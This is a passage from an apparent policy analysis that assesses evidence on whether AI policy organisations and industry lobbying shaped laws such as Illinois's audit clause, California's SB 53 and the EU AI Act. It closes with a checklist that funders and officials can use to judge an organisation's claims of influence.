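| Legislators' own aims | Plausible: they checked for themselves that auditors existed | Strong rival: few senators wanted to override states for nothing | Indirect, as above |
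| Evidence that policy organisations mattered | Moderate for Secure AI Project, weak for others | Moderate for the whole coalition, weak for any one group | Moderate for METR's effect on the terms, weak for its effect on the decision |
| What would improve the evidence | Dated requests for amendments | Interviews with staff of senators who changed their minds | Early drafts of the access terms |

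Secure AI Project worked on both the Illinois bill and SB 53 in California, but the audit clause survived only in Illinois, where two leading developers had endorsed the bill. This suggests that its support was not enough to secure the clause, though the two states may differ in many other ways. Encode has a weaker claim to credit for the clause, because it helped pass the California law that Illinois copied, and that law has no audit clause.

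The 99–1 vote against the moratorium does not show how close the decision was beforehand, because senators who privately like a clause have little reason to defend it once it is clearly going to lose. In line with Klüver's finding about coalitions, the result would probably have been the same if any one of the groups that objected had stayed silent, but this is much less likely if all of them had.

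METR's published proposal came too late to shape Anthropic's terms, but METR had probably made similar requests in private, since the two already worked closely together. METR was also a credible evaluator for Anthropic to admit. But Anthropic decided to admit an evaluator after a bad summer for the company, and OpenAI, whose summer was worse, has promised something similar. Events that affected both companies explain this more easily than METR's persuasion does.

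### Who influenced AI policy

Most of the independent research examines what industry did, and much less of it examines policy organisations. The figures on the EU AI Act mainly show access. Corporate Europe Observatory, which is a campaign group and not a neutral source, counted meetings about the Act in 2023. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of those with members of the European Parliament and 86% of those with senior Commission officials. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Logeart's results suggest that such access helps, but neither the meeting counts nor the spending figures show what the companies changed.

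OpenAI's lobbying papers provide a clearer case, in which the outcome matched the demand. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that the company successfully argued against placing its general-purpose systems in the Act's strictly regulated "high risk" category. But the final Act gave developers of general-purpose models a separate set of duties, so whether OpenAI won depends on which provisions are considered.

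For *Beyond Code* (2024), Ki, Long and colleagues, who were students in Geneva, interviewed six representatives of civil society organisations about the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The interviewees said that the technical discussions were hard to follow, that they lacked money and that private companies dominated. The students concluded that such groups could still have some influence indirectly, through advocacy and public pressure, but interviews with six people, all from civil society, are not enough to measure that influence.

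None of these sources compares every side's demands with the Act's final text, the way Klüver did for other EU laws. The material for such a study exists, including 134 pages of proposed changes that Meta sent to governments.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of US AI policy, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. It tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and civil society groups cited about nine. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

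That result has limits. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited two-thirds more sources than the businesses did and relied heavily on law. The study measures what officials received, not what they used, and companies have other ways to reach officials. The researchers also excluded more than 10,000 short comments to focus on substantial ones. About 80% of the excluded comments came from individuals, so the study shows little about ordinary people's part in the process.

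Wei and colleagues' interviews cover those other channels better. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and industry influence over academic research in 10. They worried mostly that companies would secure weak rules or none, but most did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The R Street Institute has nearly the opposite worry. It argues that alarm about a new technology shifts the agenda towards controls, which industry lobbyists can then shape to their own advantage.

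Better data would not fully resolve that disagreement. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a result that harms the public interest, and their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first could agree on who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture had occurred.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim. It reports 249 instances of capture tactics in 100 news articles and argues that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency, but it states that it does not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in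 common for 35.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. News reports may well miss most lobbying, but a gap that wide still shows how easily a collection of striking examples can exaggerate a pattern. A policy organisation's list of its own successes can exaggerate its influence in the same way.

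All of these counts would miss some influence, because a company has little left to ask for when everyone at a hearing already accepts its view of the technology. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

### What organisations claim

Organisations' own accounts usually count activity or agreement. ControlAI publishes its numbers of briefings and supporters, Not For Private Gain tracks 20 concessions that OpenAI made, and the Future of Life Institute credited companies with progress after it had graded them. These accounts can be accurate without showing what would have happened without the organisation. *A Glass Quite Empty*, a study of campaigners and world trade rules, warns against confusing inclusion or self-proclaimed success with influence. It found that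 issue groups had little or no effect on day-to-day trade policy.

Frontier AI policy is plausibly more open to outside influence than trade policy, because the subject is new and officials are short of expertise. The studies of AI policy do not test this.

Even an official citation is weak evidence that an organisation made a difference. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, perhaps to show a court that they considered them, so a group that lists its citations as achievements may be including comments that were rejected.

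A lobby may also play down its influence to avoid provoking a counter-lobby, as Dür notes. A statement from the organisation that gave way is therefore usually more credible than one from the group that lobbied it. OpenAI made such a statement when it said it had listened to civic leaders about its structure.

### Unwanted effects

A group can achieve what it wanted and still weaken oversight, for example by lending credibility to a weak practice. OpenAI wanted California to accept a signature on the EU's Code as compliance with SB 53. Groups that help build voluntary arrangements can expect companies to use these arrangements in this way to argue against binding rules. Groups can reduce the risk by stating publicly, at the start, which legal duties the arrangement does not replace.

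Work by outside organisations may also leave governments with less capacity of their own. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that AI companies buy oversight from competing private regulators, which a government would supervise. The government might then have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But the paper lists the risk that regulators would help their customers cheat, and it acknowledges that supervising them would still need robust public funding. Non-profit evaluators pose a milder version of the same problem. A legislature that thinks METR is already doing the work may see less reason to pay for CAISI, and both organisations need the same few specialists.

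Outside work could also have the opposite effect, because good work shows legislators what a public body could do with more money. There seems to be no study of which effect is larger. A funder could at least ask whether an evaluator trains officials and publishes its methods, so that a government could take over the work.

Rules can also become tied to one group's measure. Three states use the same 10²⁶ threshold as the 2023 executive order that RAND helped to draft. Sharing a threshold makes their laws easier to comply with, but if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, several legislatures may have to correct the same mistake. Tran and colleagues found that just 38 commenters made 55% of organisations' citations of their own work, and 13 of the 38 were civil society organisations. An official who relies on such a group for a definition should set a date to review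 the definition and ask a rival group to criticise it.

Opposing a deal can also mean losing the useful measures in it. *A Glass Quite Empty* argues that activism against any World Trade Organization agreement ruled out a deal to limit farm subsidies. Groups that have helped to block federal preemption should count the safety duties offered in return as a loss, even if they still think they were right to refuse.

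### A checklist for funders and officials

1. Which decision does the group say it changed, and what does it think would have happened otherwise? A prediction written before the decision is worth much more than an explanation written afterwards.
2. Who asked for the same thing earlier, and who else was asking at the time?
3. What did the group ask for and fail to get? Ask it to rank its demands in advance, so that it cannot later call a minor clause its main aim.
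4. Will someone with no reason to help the group, such as an opponent or a neutral official, confirm its account?
5. Where did the group try the same thing and lose, and where did others succeed without it?
6. If the win belongs to a coalition, what did this member add that no other could have supplied?
7. Has the new rule or promise changed what any company does?
8. If the group closed next year, could a public body continue the work?

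A small grant does not justify a full investigation. For most of them, the first four questions and two phone calls will be enough.
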